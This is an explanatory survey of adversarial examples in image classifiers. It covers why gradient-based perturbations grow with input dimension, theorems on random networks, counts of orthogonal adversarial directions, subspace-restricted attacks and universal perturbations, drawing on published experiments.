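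It may seem odd that a classifier can be accurate and tolerant of noise while almost every input lies close to its boundary. Sutton and colleagues show how this can happen with two classes spread over two balls of radius 1, separated by a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Let the centres be only 0.1 apart, so that the balls overlap heavily, let d be 10,000, and spread the points evenly over each ball. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball lies very close to any plane through its centre. As a result:

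- the classifier mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million;
- a well-aimed step of length 0.1 fools it on all but about 2 in a million;
- a random step from a ball of radius 0.1 makes it wrong on at most about 3 points in 100,000.

This tolerance of noise depends on the typical input lying some distance from the boundary. In another model, Sutton and colleagues let that distance shrink towards zero as d grows, and the chance that random noise changes the label then stays fixed. They also warn that noise of fixed ℓ∞ size gets longer in ℓ2 as d grows, so its chance of changing the label need not vanish. In the single neuron above, for example, random signs reverse the output about 1% of the time at every d.

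Adding noise is therefore a poor way to find or remove adversarial examples. When Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with large random noise, the networks lost a lot of accuracy and were not much harder to attack.

### From one neuron to a deep network

A deep network passes its input through many layers, and their effects on the gradient might build up or cancel out. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, on average over random weights, they leave the √d growth intact. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks whose logits feed a cross-entropy loss, under five assumptions:

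- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output visits a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Two different weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.

The last three hold by design in a network that engineers have initialised in the usual way and not yet trained, and the first is a good approximation there. Under these assumptions each entry of the gradient has a typical size proportional to 1/√d, and

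‖g‖_q grows like d^(1/q − 1/2), so that ε_p‖g‖_q grows like √d,

where q belongs to the norm dual to ℓp. The second statement uses the conversion between budgets, ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p). For ℓ∞, the budget is constant and ‖g‖₁ grows like √d. For ℓ2, the gradient's length is constant and the budget grows like √d. For ℓ1, the largest entry shrinks like 1/√d, apart from a slowly growing factor, while the budget grows like d. The product is √d each time.

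Without the conversion, choosing ℓ2 and holding the budget fixed could make the growth disappear. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend the conversion by noting that the average squared pixel value of a natural image stays about the same at any resolution, so the length of x grows like √d. If ε₂ also grows like √d, the perturbation stays equally faint relative to the image.

In the proof, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input number is a sum over all the paths from that input to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise. If we square this sum and average over the random weights, the products of different paths average to zero, leaving only the squared contribution of each path. Each connection contributes a factor of 2/n from the variance of its weight and 1/2 from the chance that the ReLU is on, which multiply to 1/n,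 where n is the number of inputs to the receiving neuron. With 3,072 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, there are 100 × 100 paths, each contributing 1/(3,072 × 100 × 100), so the mean squared derivative is 1/3,072. The hidden layer widths cancel, so the typical derivative is 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, with weights set by the model's probabilities, and it scales in the same way.

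A second theorem extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the image. It does not cover residual networks, which have fixed-weight connections that skip layers.

Starting with smaller weights is not an easy fix, because in a deep network the signal would fade from layer to layer until training became impossible. Rescaling all the weights of a finished network doesn't help either, because it changes the loss but not the predicted labels.

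Average pooling is a partial exception. A pooling layer replaces each small block of values with its mean, so each value in a block of n has weight 1/n, which is much smaller than a typical random weight of about 1/√n. The theory predicts that if a network shrinks the image using only such layers, its gradients will not grow with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each method of shrinking the image, and those with average pooling were more robust than the others. The average-pooling networks were still more vulnerable than predicted, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger.

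### Enlarging the pictures

Training breaks the theorem's assumptions about the weights, so the theorem does not apply to trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying each pixel into a square block. This raises d from 3,072 to 12,288, 49,152 and 196,608, doubling √d at each step. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at every size, and spaced out the convolutions' weights so that each convolution covered the same part of the picture. They attacked the networks using PGD with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range.

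After ordinary training, the average ‖g‖₁ on test pictures grew in proportion to √d, and the share of pictures on which the attack could fool the model rose with it. This growth did not appear on the training pictures. Accuracy without an attack was the same at every picture size.

Enlarging the pictures did not make the task harder, because a network could begin by averaging each block back into one pixel. If an attacker moves every copy of a pixel by at most ε, their average also moves by at most ε, so such a network would be exactly as robust on the large pictures as on the small ones. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from what the networks learned.

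Results from PGD training, in which the network trains on pictures that PGD has already perturbed, support this reading. In this experiment, increasing the budget during training made ‖g‖₁ grow more slowly with √d, until the growth disappeared. Accuracy barely fell until the growth was nearly gone. At equal accuracy, networks for different picture sizes were about equally vulnerable, as if they had learned to shrink the pictures back to 32 by 32.

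The explanation also requires that a network's vulnerability come from its gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks by six methods, including gradient penalties and PGD training, and plotted vulnerability against the average gradient norm. The points lay close to a single curve regardless of training method. The linear approximation is still imprecise. On the largest images, the gradient at the original point was on average about half as large as the gradients around it, so the loss rose about twice as fast as the first-order estimate.

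### Does the class signal grow as well?

A larger change in the score matters only if the score itself has not grown as much. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this objection to Goodfellow and colleagues in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as d grows, w·δ and w·x both grow in proportion to d, so the change does not get larger relative to the original score.

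They tested this on the MNIST task of telling 3s from 7s, using the digits at 28 by 28 pixels and again enlarged to 200 by 200, which multiplied d by 51. A linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes, had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbation had to have an ℓ2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 on the small images and 0.155 on the large ones, so the attack was as visible after the enlargement as before.

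They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 picture is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving a picture to the classifier's boundary therefore means turning the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that picture halfway between the classes.

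A short calculation shows when each side is right. Centre the pixel values so that the boundary passes through zero. The smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbation then has size |w·x|/‖w‖₁. Let s be the root mean square of the input numbers, θ the angle between x and w, and c the alignment of sign(w) with w, which is 0.80 for Gaussian weights. Since w·x = ‖w‖₂ · s√d · cos θ and ‖w‖₁ = c√d · ‖w‖₂, the factors of √d cancel:

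smallest ε = s|cos θ|/c.

The formula no longer contains the dimension, so the dimension matters only if it changes the angle θ or the value of c, which depends on how evenly the weights are spread.

If the difference between the classes is spread along the weights, cos θ does not depend on d, so the smallest ε in the half-black, half-white problem is 0.5 at any resolution. If the weights are random and unrelated to the picture, cos θ is typically about 1/√d. For s = 1, the smallest ε is about 0.023 at d = 3,072 and 0.003 at d = 150,528. The second value is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image.

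A trained classifier may lie between these extremes. Suppose that 100 pixels carry the class signal, each at +0.5 or −0.5, and the rest are uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The classifier gives each useful pixel a weight of 1 and every other pixel a stray weight of size 0.05. The signal contributes 50 to the score. At d = 150,528, the noise pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 5.6, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But an attacker can shift every pixel by ε in the direction that moves the score toward the boundary, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. The stray weights contribute about 7,500 to that sum, and the useful ones contribute 100. The table gives the smallest ε that reaches the boundary in each case.

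| Weights | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread along the class signal (half-black, half-white pictures) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 useful weights and many stray ones | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Random | 0.023 | 0.003 |

In the middle row, accuracy stays almost perfect while robustness collapses. This happens because the effects of stray weights cancel on ordinary pictures, just as they do on noise. The stray weights therefore do little harm to accuracy on those pictures, and training for accuracy does little to remove them.

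Tanay and Griffin's own, similar explanation is that a boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt barely affects accuracy but brings the boundary very close to the data. In their linear experiments, strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept the tilt small, while weak regularisation let the classifier overfit and produced strong adversarial examples.

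The objection shows that high dimension and linearity are not enough by themselves, but it does not show that real networks avoid the growth in vulnerability. Enlarging the pictures made Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' convolutional networks more vulnerable but not the support vector machine, and the kind of model probably explains the difference. A linear support vector machine's weight vector is a weighted sum of training pictures, so smoothly enlarged digits give it smooth weights, whereas a convolutional network's gradient need not be smooth.

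Tanay and Griffin also doubt that linear models on MNIST are a good guide to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that people could not recognise the attack pattern for 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin argue that the pattern looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, and that the perturbations are plainly visible. By contrast, attacks on deep networks that classify photographs are invisible and look like fine-grained noise.

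### Why random networks are easy to attack

The bottom row of that table has a counterpart for nonlinear networks. For a linear function f(x) = w·x, the gradient ∇f is w, and |f(x)| equals ‖∇f‖‖x‖|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and x and all lengths are in ℓ2. If w points in a random direction, |cos θ| is about 1/√d, so |f(x)| is about ‖∇f‖‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the surface where f changes sign is |f(x)|/‖∇f‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. That is 1.8% of the input's length at d = 3,072 and 0.26% at d = 150,528.

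A nonlinear function behaves the same way if its gradient barely changes over such a short step. A series of theorems shows that this is true of most networks with random weights and a single output whose sign serves as the label.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. It proves that, for any fixed nonzero input x, moving about ‖x‖/√d along the gradient, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with probability tending to 1 as the input dimension d grows. Only a few ReLUs switch off along such a short path, and the gradient stays large enough to push the output through zero.

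Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough. Their network has k hidden units and computes

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))/√k,

where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, the entries of each wᵢ are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and ψ is the activation function. They take inputs of length √d, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For a smooth ψ, the argument has three parts:

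- |f(x)| is about 1, because k terms of random sign add up to about √k.
- ‖∇f(x)‖ is also about 1, for the same reason.
- A step δ changes the gradient by at most about ‖δ‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, because the curvature contributions of different units also have random signs and largely cancel.

A step of length about 1 against the gradient therefore lowers a positive f by about 1, while the gradient changes by only a few per cent when d is in the thousands. A slightly longer step takes f below zero. The function may be very complicated over distances comparable to √d, but the attacker doesn't need to go that far. Bubeck and colleagues see the result as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that networks are too linear. With a smooth activation, the result holds for any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero,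 they need a separate proof and narrower limits on the width.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the one-step result in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* to ReLU networks of any fixed depth whose layers do not differ too much in width. The step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. If the number of layers grows as a power of d, the effect can disappear, because a random ReLU network's output is then nearly constant and no small step changes its sign.

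Later work dropped other restrictions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth, but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the output of a random convolutional network with a probability of at least 95%. Their proof requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and layers whose width does not increase too much from one to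 the next. They note that the step can hardly be made shorter, since even a random linear function usually requires one of that order.

### What carries over to trained networks

The gap between attacks and noise carries over most directly, because it requires no assumption about training. Wherever the loss is close to linear, with gradient g, the worst ℓ∞ step of size ε raises it by ε‖g‖₁, while a step of the same size with random signs changes it by about ε‖g‖₂. The ratio is c√d, where c is now the cosine similarity between sign(g) and g. For a 224 by 224 color image, the ratio is about 310 if the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian. If the gradient is uneven enough that c is only 0.1, the ratio is still 39.

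It is less certain that the boundary is also this close in trained networks. A random network has learned nothing about its inputs, so its output is small compared with ‖∇f‖‖x‖. Training should enlarge the output on real pictures and so move them away from the boundary, but the theorems do not determine how far. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of 2 to 8 layers trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled every digit to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d = 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, which is further than in a random network but still a modest fraction of the digit's length.

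The evidence that trained models become more vulnerable as d grows is mainly experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found this using enlarged pictures. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that attacks also get easier with resolution on images photographed at high resolution, though they leave the cause open.

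Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu mention one theorem that does cover trained networks. It shows that two-layer ReLU networks that classify their whole training set correctly are vulnerable if that set has no more than about √d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is about 55 examples, far fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

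## How many directions work?

Under an ℓ2 budget, the gradient g is the best first-order direction, but an attacker rarely needs the best one. If the budget is larger than the minimal perturbation, a direction that captures only part of the slope can still carry the input across the decision boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues asked how many such directions there are. Tilting a successful direction very slightly usually gives another one, which would make a plain count infinite, so they counted directions at right angles to one another, where none has a component along another.

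### The most orthogonal directions there can be

Suppose an attacker wants k mutually orthogonal directions, each with an alignment of at least α with g. The largest possible k is

min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

To see why k cannot be larger, let u₁, …, u_k be the directions, each of length 1, and let ĝ = g/‖g‖₂. The alignment of uᵢ with g is then uᵢ·ĝ. If k = d, the directions form a complete set of axes, and by Pythagoras the squares of the alignments add up to the squared length of ĝ, which is 1. With fewer than d directions some of those terms are missing, so

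(u₁·ĝ)² + … + (u_k·ĝ)² ≤ 1.

This is Bessel's inequality. Each of the k terms is at least α², so kα² ≤ 1. Also, k cannot exceed d, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions.

An attacker can reach this limit. The diagonal between k of the coordinate axes, e₁ to e_k, is z = (e₁ + … + e_k)/√k. It has length 1, and its alignment with each axis is 1/√k, which is at least α because k ≤ 1/α². Rotating the axes and z together until z points along g preserves lengths and angles, so the rotated axes are k orthogonal directions that each have alignment 1/√k with g. In three dimensions, these directions are the three edges that leave the bottom corner of a cube balanced on that corner, with g pointing straight up. Each edge is about 55 degrees from the vertical.

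A step of length ε with alignment α raises the loss by about εα‖g‖₂. If the loss has to rise by γ for the label to change, the attacker needs

α = γ/(ε‖g‖₂).

(Tramèr and colleagues print this ratio inverted, which would make the number of directions grow as the task gets harder.) The shortest step that achieves the rise has length r = γ/‖g‖₂, so α = r/ε and the number of directions is (ε/r)², rounded down and capped at d. An attacker whose budget is twice the minimal perturbation has 4 orthogonal directions to choose from, and one whose budget is ten times the minimal perturbation has 100.

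### Numerous and rare at once

For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, there are 100 orthogonal directions with alignment α = 0.1. Each is about 84 degrees from g and gives a tenth of the largest possible rise in loss.

Yet an attacker who picks directions at random will almost never find one that works. The alignment of a random direction with g is roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.018. An alignment of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 70 million.

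Many orthogonal directions can work even though a random direction almost never does, because the count concerns dimensions and the probability concerns volume. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of all directions lie within 2 degrees of perpendicular to g. A cone extending 84 degrees from g is almost as wide as a half-space, but it misses that thin band, which contains nearly all the volume. As d grows, the band gets thinner while the count stays at 1/α². For an image of 150,528 numbers, there are still 100 orthogonal directions with alignment 0.1, but the chance that a random direction is aligned at least that well is about 10⁻³³⁰.

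The 100 directions also span a subspace that contains the whole gradient g. Their squared alignments with g add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the 2,972 orthogonal axes needed to complete the basis are all exactly perpendicular to g. Adding the 100 directions gives a vector that points along g. An attacker who knows g can therefore construct all of them, but one who doesn't must first learn something about g, for instance by estimating it from queries.

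### Counting directions in trained networks

The lemma assumes that the loss is linear, which is only approximately true of a network, so Tramèr and colleagues used it to propose directions and then tested each one. For each picture, they computed g, built a set of orthogonal steps for a given value of γ, and ran the network on every perturbed picture. They didn't know what value of γ was enough, so they tried several and kept the set for which the network misclassified the most pictures. They call the method the gradient aligned adversarial subspace.

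They ran it on MNIST with steps of ℓ2 length up to 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, and checked how many of the successful steps also fooled a second network. They also tried two other ways of finding orthogonal perturbations. The table gives averages per image.

| Networks | Method | Orthogonal directions that fool the first network | Of these, fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Gradient aligned | 44.28 | 24.87 |
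| Fully connected | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Second-order | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Convolutional | Gradient aligned | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The second-order method greedily finds the best step under a quadratic approximation of the loss, then looks for the best step orthogonal to it. The first step points almost exactly along g, which leaves almost no slope in any orthogonal direction, so the second step fails. The gradient-aligned method gets 44 directions by giving each a small share of the slope. The convex optimisation method searches only the region around the picture in which a ReLU network is exactly linear, so it misses successful steps that leave that region.

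The number of working directions averages 44 but exceeds 200 for the most vulnerable digits. This average is higher than a rough estimate from the formula. For a similar network, the researchers measured an average distance of 1.64 to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction, which gives (5/1.64)², or about 9. Averaging probably explains part of the difference, because (5/r)² becomes very large for the few digits that lie close to the boundary. The other classes may explain another part. Most of each step is perpendicular to g, and with ten possible labels, that part of the step can move the input towards a different wrong label.

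If two directions both have alignment α with g, any mixture of them with positive weights is at least as well aligned, so the successes should fill a connected region. As expected, random perturbations of length 5 from the span of these directions fooled the two fully connected networks 99% and 89% of the time in the experiment, and the two convolutional networks 80% and 63% of the time. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) call the region a cone in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and acknowledge that "subspace" is the wrong word. A subspace would also contain the zero perturbation, which changes nothing, and the reverse of every step, which to first order lowers the loss.

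The same paper carries the construction over to ℓ∞ budgets. A step that moves every input number by ε is ε times a list of +1s and −1s, so the task is to find k such lists that are orthogonal to each other and agree with sign(g) as often as possible. The solution uses a regular Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal and all have the same sum, √k. For k = 4 the rows are

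(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1).

To make each of the four perturbations, the attacker repeats one row until it is as long as the input and multiplies it, entry by entry, by sign(g). Each perturbation moves three quarters of the input numbers in the same direction as FGSM and the rest in the opposite direction. If the attacker assigns input numbers to positions at random, each perturbation raises the loss by half as much as FGSM on average. For k perturbations, the average gain from each is ε‖g‖₁/√k, and no set of k orthogonal sign patterns can agree better with sign(g). With k = 100, each pattern needs to match the gradient's signs on only 55% of the input numbers.

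Tramèr and colleagues applied this method to 500 ImageNet photographs that a standard network, Inception v3, classified correctly, looking for at most 100 directions per photograph. They found more than 50 for 30% of the photographs. When they tested a version of the network trained on single-step attacks, at budgets of 10/256 and 16/256, they found no directions for about 80% of the photographs and at least 90 for most of the others. Finding none does not prove that a photograph is safe, because the method tries only directions related to g, and training on single-step attacks had made g a poor guide to the loss.

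An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has fewer directions to choose from than one who will accept any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations aimed at a chosen label were only slightly harder to make, and that the difference shrank as the input dimension grew.

### Directions that also fool another model

In the MNIST experiment, 56% of the orthogonal directions transferred between the fully connected networks, and 15% between the convolutional ones. A full step along the gradient transferred much more often, at 94% and 69%. This may be because a weakly aligned step barely crosses the first network's boundary, while the gradient step goes well past it.

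Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the boundaries of different models are. They moved from a test picture along a fixed direction until each model changed its label, then compared the distances. For two fully connected networks, the first boundary was 1.64 away on average along the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32, so a step of length 5 easily crosses both. When the second network had trained on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop the attack. The boundaries of most pairs of models were also close in random directions and in the direction of the nearest picture of another class. The gaps were much larger, however, for attacks computed on a support vector machine.

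Models can share adversarial directions because they learn from the same data. To show this, researchers made perturbations for 3s and 7s without using any model. They moved every digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
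| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

A person can still read the shifted digits, although some show a faint trace of the other digit. Three of the four models do no better, or only slightly better, than chance. The convolutional network, whose features depend least on this direction, does best.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models trained on the same data. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues changed two pixels in the centre of each picture so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this clue, because neither pixel alone predicts the digit. A quadratic model can classify every picture correctly by multiplying the two values. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. After it, both models were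 still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. The dataset is contrived, and the researchers leave open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

### Searching inside a random subspace

So far the attacker could choose any direction in the input space. Suppose instead that the attacker can only combine m randomly chosen directions, so δ must lie in a random m-dimensional subspace. The best first-order step is then along the projection of g onto that subspace.

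The input space has d orthogonal axes, which can be chosen so that m lie inside the subspace and the other d − m are orthogonal to it. The squared components of g along all d axes add up to ‖g‖₂². Since the subspace is random, no axis is special, and each squared component averages ‖g‖₂²/d. The m axes inside the subspace therefore account for m/d of the squared length on average. This gives the projection of g onto the subspace a length of about √(m/d) · ‖g‖₂, so the attacker achieves about √(m/d) of the best possible rise in loss.

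For a CIFAR-10 picture, 31 random directions make up about 1% of the dimensions, so their best combination has an alignment of about √0.01 = 0.1 with g. Each direction alone has a typical alignment of only 0.018, and there is almost no chance that any of the 31 reaches 0.1. An attacker can therefore find a fairly good direction by searching among combinations of very few random ones.

For a linear classifier f with weights w, confining the perturbation to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space raises the distance to the boundary from |f(x)|/‖w‖₂ to |f(x)| divided by the length of w's projection onto that subspace. The new distance is about √(d/m) times the old one. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this, with explicit bounds on how much the ratio varies by chance. Once m is at least 250, the ratio rarely differs from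 √(d/m) by more than about 14%. At m = 1, the perturbation follows a single random direction and must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one. When m is 1% of d, about ten times the worst-case length is enough.

For nonlinear classifiers, the result holds if the decision boundary is flat enough. Let r be the distance to the boundary. The attacker has to travel about r√(d/m), nearly all of it parallel to the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R bends away from its flat approximation by about s²/(2R), which here is r²d/(2mR). This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than r·d/(2m). The proof by Fawzi and colleagues requires a radius of at least about 500r when m is 1% of d, and their definition of curvature uses the worst point on the whole boundary between two classes. They could not check this demanding condition in so many dimensions,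 so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary was nearly flat except at the corners where several classes meet.

The prediction itself is easier to test. For 1,000 pictures per network, they drew a random subspace, searched for the smallest successful perturbation inside it, and divided its length by the length of the smallest one in the full space. The table shows this ratio divided by √(d/m), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement with the prediction.

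| Network | Pictures | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F | ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

This agreement is surprisingly close, given that the formula uses no information about the networks. It is also better evidence for near-flat boundaries than the success of FGSM, because it tests how the required length changes with m, and a strongly curved boundary would make that length depart from the formula.

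As a demonstration, they restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random places and sizes. This subspace had about 1 dimension for every 228 in the input space. They still found an imperceptible perturbation that changed the label to "pineapple". The words do not span a random subspace, so the theorem doesn't cover this case. If it did, it would predict a step about √228 ≈ 15 times the minimal one.

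### How the budget trades against the number of dimensions

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) asked the same question for other norms in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They measured how often an attack succeeds when its perturbation has size at most ε and changes at most m of the d input numbers.

On ImageNet, they attacked a ResNet50 network on 10,000 validation photographs. For each photograph, they chose a new random set of input numbers and ran PGD for 16 steps, changing only those numbers. They repeated this for 8 set sizes and 8 perturbation budgets. They counted an attack as successful if the final label was wrong, even if the network had already misclassified the photograph before the attack (its accuracy was about 73%).

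The success rate fell clearly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input numbers. More usefully, the curves of success against budget for different m had nearly the same shape, and fell on top of one another once the researchers plotted them against

ε(m/d)^(1/q), where ℓq is the norm dual to the budget's.

This is εm/d for an ℓ∞ budget, where q is 1, and ε√(m/d) for an ℓ2 budget. A small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

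The formula follows from the best first-order gain, ε‖g‖_q. The q-th power of ‖g‖_q is a sum with one term per input number. Choosing m of the d input numbers at random keeps, on average, a fraction m/d of that sum, so the norm is multiplied by (m/d)^(1/q). For ℓ2, this agrees with the result of Fawzi and colleagues.

In practice, an attacker who controls only 1% of the input numbers needs 10 times the ℓ2 budget, or 100 times the ℓ∞ budget, to succeed as often as one who controls them all. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it in the numbers they control, whereas an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each number separately. A hundredfold increase is often impossible for images because pixel values have a fixed range.

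The rule fails for ℓ1, where q is infinite and the exponent is zero, so under the rule m would not matter. In fact, the attack depends on the largest gradient entry among the numbers the attacker controls, which shrinks as m shrinks, but slowly. If the entries are Gaussian, the largest of 1,505 is about three quarters as big as the largest of 150,528. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction of this kind, which helped for the smallest sets but overshot for larger ones. Their ℓ1 results are also less reliable, because on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet attack success sometimes fell as the budget rose, which points to a problem with the optimiser.

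They regard the agreement with a linear toy model as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in many dimensions. It does support that view, but only for random sets of input numbers, and an attacker who chooses a subspace carefully can do better.

### Subspaces that hold more of the gradient

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give a general criterion for which subspaces work. They call a subspace adversarially (α, δ)-viable if the unit gradient's projection onto it has length at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. (Here δ is a probability, not a perturbation.) A subspace perpendicular to the gradient is useless to first order at any perturbation budget.

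Random subspaces pass this test easily. In 3,072 dimensions, a random subspace of 307 dimensions typically holds √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of the gradient's length, and by their bound, the chance that it holds less than 0.22 is under 1 in 2 million. Their practical example is SimBA, a black-box attack on ImageNet models. It changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

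An attacker who has seen gradients for many inputs can do better by choosing the subspace where those gradients concentrate. The attacker can find it from the covariance matrix of the unit gradients. The matrix's eigenvectors are orthogonal directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the unit gradients along that direction. If the k largest eigenvalues sum to s, the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors contains, on average, at least a share s of the gradient's squared length. Since this share can never exceed 1, few inputs can have a low share when the average is close to 1. The fraction of inputs with less than α of the gradient's length inside the subspace is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). With s = 0.9, at least 86% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length inside.

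They use viability to derive a lower bound on the attack's success rate. The bound assumes that the gradient changes slowly and that the budget is small enough for the linear estimate to hold. An attack within the subspace then fools the classifier on at least the share of inputs whose estimated distance to the boundary is below αε/2, minus the share for which the subspace holds too little of the gradient and the share whose gradient is very weak. The theory covers two-class classifiers. In tests that included a convolutional network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s, the measured success rates stayed above the bounds.

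### One direction for many inputs

The extreme case is a subspace of one dimension. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ that changes a network's label for most natural photographs. Their algorithm starts from δ = 0 and goes through a set of training pictures. Whenever adding δ to a picture x leaves its label unchanged, the algorithm uses the *DeepFool* method to compute the smallest extra step that would change the label, and adds that step to δ. If δ then exceeds the budget, the algorithm shrinks it back. It repeats this over the set until δ changes the labels of enough pictures.

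For each of six ImageNet networks, a single perturbation computed from 10,000 training pictures changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. The ℓ∞ budget was 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, one for every two classes, still changed the labels of more than 30% of new photographs.

The success of a universal perturbation would be unsurprising in a linear two-class model, whose gradient has the same direction for every input of a class. In a deep network, the direction can vary between inputs. If gradients pointed in every direction equally often, the squared alignment between g and any fixed direction u would average 1/d over all inputs. The typical alignment would be 1/√d, or 0.0026 for these photographs, and a step along u would go against the gradient for half of them. A small universal perturbation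 could hardly work under those conditions, so its success suggests that the gradients of many different photographs have a common component.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' two-class experiments, the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was far bigger than the rest. Its eigenvector, used as a universal perturbation, fooled the classifiers on a share of inputs that grew rapidly with the perturbation budget. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had already built universal perturbations in a similar way, from the directions that most disturb a hidden layer across a batch of images. Its method reduces to FGSM when the batch contains one image and the loss replaces the hidden layer.

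An eigenvector defines an axis but not which way to move along it. An attacker who can choose the sign for each input needs only the axis, but a universal perturbation has to use the same sign for every input. Dohmatob and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking only one of the two classes. With many classes the sign may matter less, since moving either way along the axis can lead to a wrong label.

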